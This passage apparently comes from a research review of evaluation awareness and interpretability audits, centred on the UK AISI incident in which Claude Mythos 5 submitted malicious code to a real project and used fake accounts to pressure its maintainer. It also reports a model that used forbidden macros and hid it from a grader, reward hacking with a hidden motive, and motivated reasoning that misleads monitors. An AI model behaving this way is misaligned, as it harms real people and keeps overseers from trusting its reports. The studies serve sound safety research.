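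Evidence from more natural cases is discouraging. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether tools that read activations help predict if an edit to a prompt will change a model's behavior. None of the three tools, including natural language autoencoders, outperformed predictions from the transcript alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but almost never connected them. Among the claims where the edit did change the behavior, an AI judge found an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6%. Likewise, a description that mentions a safety test next to a refusal does not show whether the test led to the refusal.

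Bazzani and Mossing found something similar when Qwen3-8B answered 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong one in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, the descriptions had to reveal whether the square had misled it. The descriptions got better at this early in training, then stopped improving, and none of the changes the researchers made to the autoencoder clearly helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

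With longer training, reconstruction kept improving, but scores for identifying the period of a book and for describing how the model solved a math problem fell after an early peak. This supports Šekrst and Geld's argument, since the training objective and the auditor's purpose can conflict.

Natural language autoencoders do better when a model has been trained to hide something. Anthropic trained a small Claude model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide its motive. An AI auditor using the autoencoders identified the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts without access to the training data. With other tools, it succeeded in less than 3% of attempts.

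### A real person treated as part of a test

Most audits look for models that recognize a test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered the opposite problem during a cybersecurity exercise. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that internet access was deliberately on and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

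In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

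*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistake caused the attack by correcting it and replaying the run at AISI. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. They ran the model 25 times with each number of statements. Another model simulated the results of Mythos 5's actions, so nothing reached the real internet.

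Mythos 5 continued the attack, or prepared to, in every run with all 16 statements. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues find these runs concerning because the instruction was explicit. The fall from 25 to 3 also shows that the model usually took account of the summary, but it responded to the instruction and not to facts that should have led to the same decision.

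The researchers also used the edited summaries to ask Mythos 5 about the situation directly. With about four added statements, it answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but the attack rate in the matching runs did not change. Five of the other six models in this comparison also often attacked in circumstances where they answered that doing so would cause real harm. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three models, including Mythos 5.

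A model's answer about whether its situation is real can therefore be a poor guide to how it will act. The studies of open models found that some could represent that they were being tested without reporting it. When Mythos 5 reported that a target was real, it did not always act accordingly.

The added statements about the real internet were false in the replay itself, a weakness that was hard to avoid. A model that noticed the simulation could continue without expecting to harm anyone. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis for this reason. In AISI's wider tests, Mythos 5 rarely stated that its tool results were fabricated, so noticing the simulation probably doesn't explain its behavior.

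### Poor evidence for a simulation

Järviniemi and colleagues asked each model whether the maintainer was real and listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the answers. Mythos 5's most common one treated a file in the maintainer's project, which held instructions for an AI coding assistant, as a sign that the exercise's designers had planted the project as a target. Many real programmers have such a file, so it should have barely changed the model's estimate of the odds of a simulation. In other answers, Mythos 5 treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial.

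All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did. The researchers conclude that it was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", in which the goal of completing the task influences the conclusion. They say they would need more information about its training to confirm the cause.

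The one-sided errors only moderately support the idea that the model was biased toward whatever conclusion allowed it to continue. The maintainer was real, so a model that reached the correct conclusion had good evidence available and less need for bad arguments. A replay with a simulated target would be a useful comparison. In that replay, a biased model should still accept weak evidence of a simulation but demand strong evidence of a real person.

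Such reasoning also makes oversight harder, because a monitor that relies on a model's written reasoning may accept a harmful action if the reasoning presents it as harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about one of its own incidents.

Anthropic had examined four such incidents in a separate assessment. In those cases, the testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected it to the open internet. Claude therefore had a good initial reason to think its targets were not real, whereas Mythos 5 had no such reason in AISI's exercise.

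### Better behavior and greater suspicion in newer models

AISI also built 100 simulated exercises to see how widespread the behavior was. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the share in which its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Stated that results were fabricated |
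|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two suspicions that the term "evaluation awareness" usually covers. If a model suspects that its surroundings are simulated, it may attack more freely than it would in reality, and the test will overstate the danger. If it suspects that someone is testing its alignment, it may hold back, and the test will understate the danger. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the model may have suspected a simulation, but its attacks still went beyond what the instructions allowed.

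The low rates of misbehavior for newer Claude models are hard to interpret because these models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. Mythos 5 raised it in only 2% of runs, although it identified a test 45% of the time when asked afterwards. AISI therefore can't tell whether the newer models behaved better because their alignment had improved or because they recognized the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

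The models' stated reasons for stopping give some indication of why they stopped. When Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 held back, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the exercise. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but like Mythos 5 it mostly cited practical obstacles, so its 0% may reflect limited ability more than restraint. However, a model that suspected an alignment test might also cite harm or the limits of the exercise because those reasons are more acceptable.

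System cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's testing, contain some evidence about whether models recognize tests. According to Bazzani and Mossing, the card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports activation descriptions in which the model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading. The card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a training task that prohibited macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used one anyway and set a variable to indicate that it had not. The activation descriptions characterized this as a way to mislead a grader.

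Models also suspect tests during real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card addendum for GPT-6.1 Sol, which reported reasoning about a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal use. That share is small, but real tasks greatly outnumber tests. If 2% of 10,000 tasks were tests, and a model stated its suspicion in 24% of tests and 0.76% of real tasks, it would be right 48 times and wrong about 74 times. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat harmful behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when a model has reasoned that its situation is not real.
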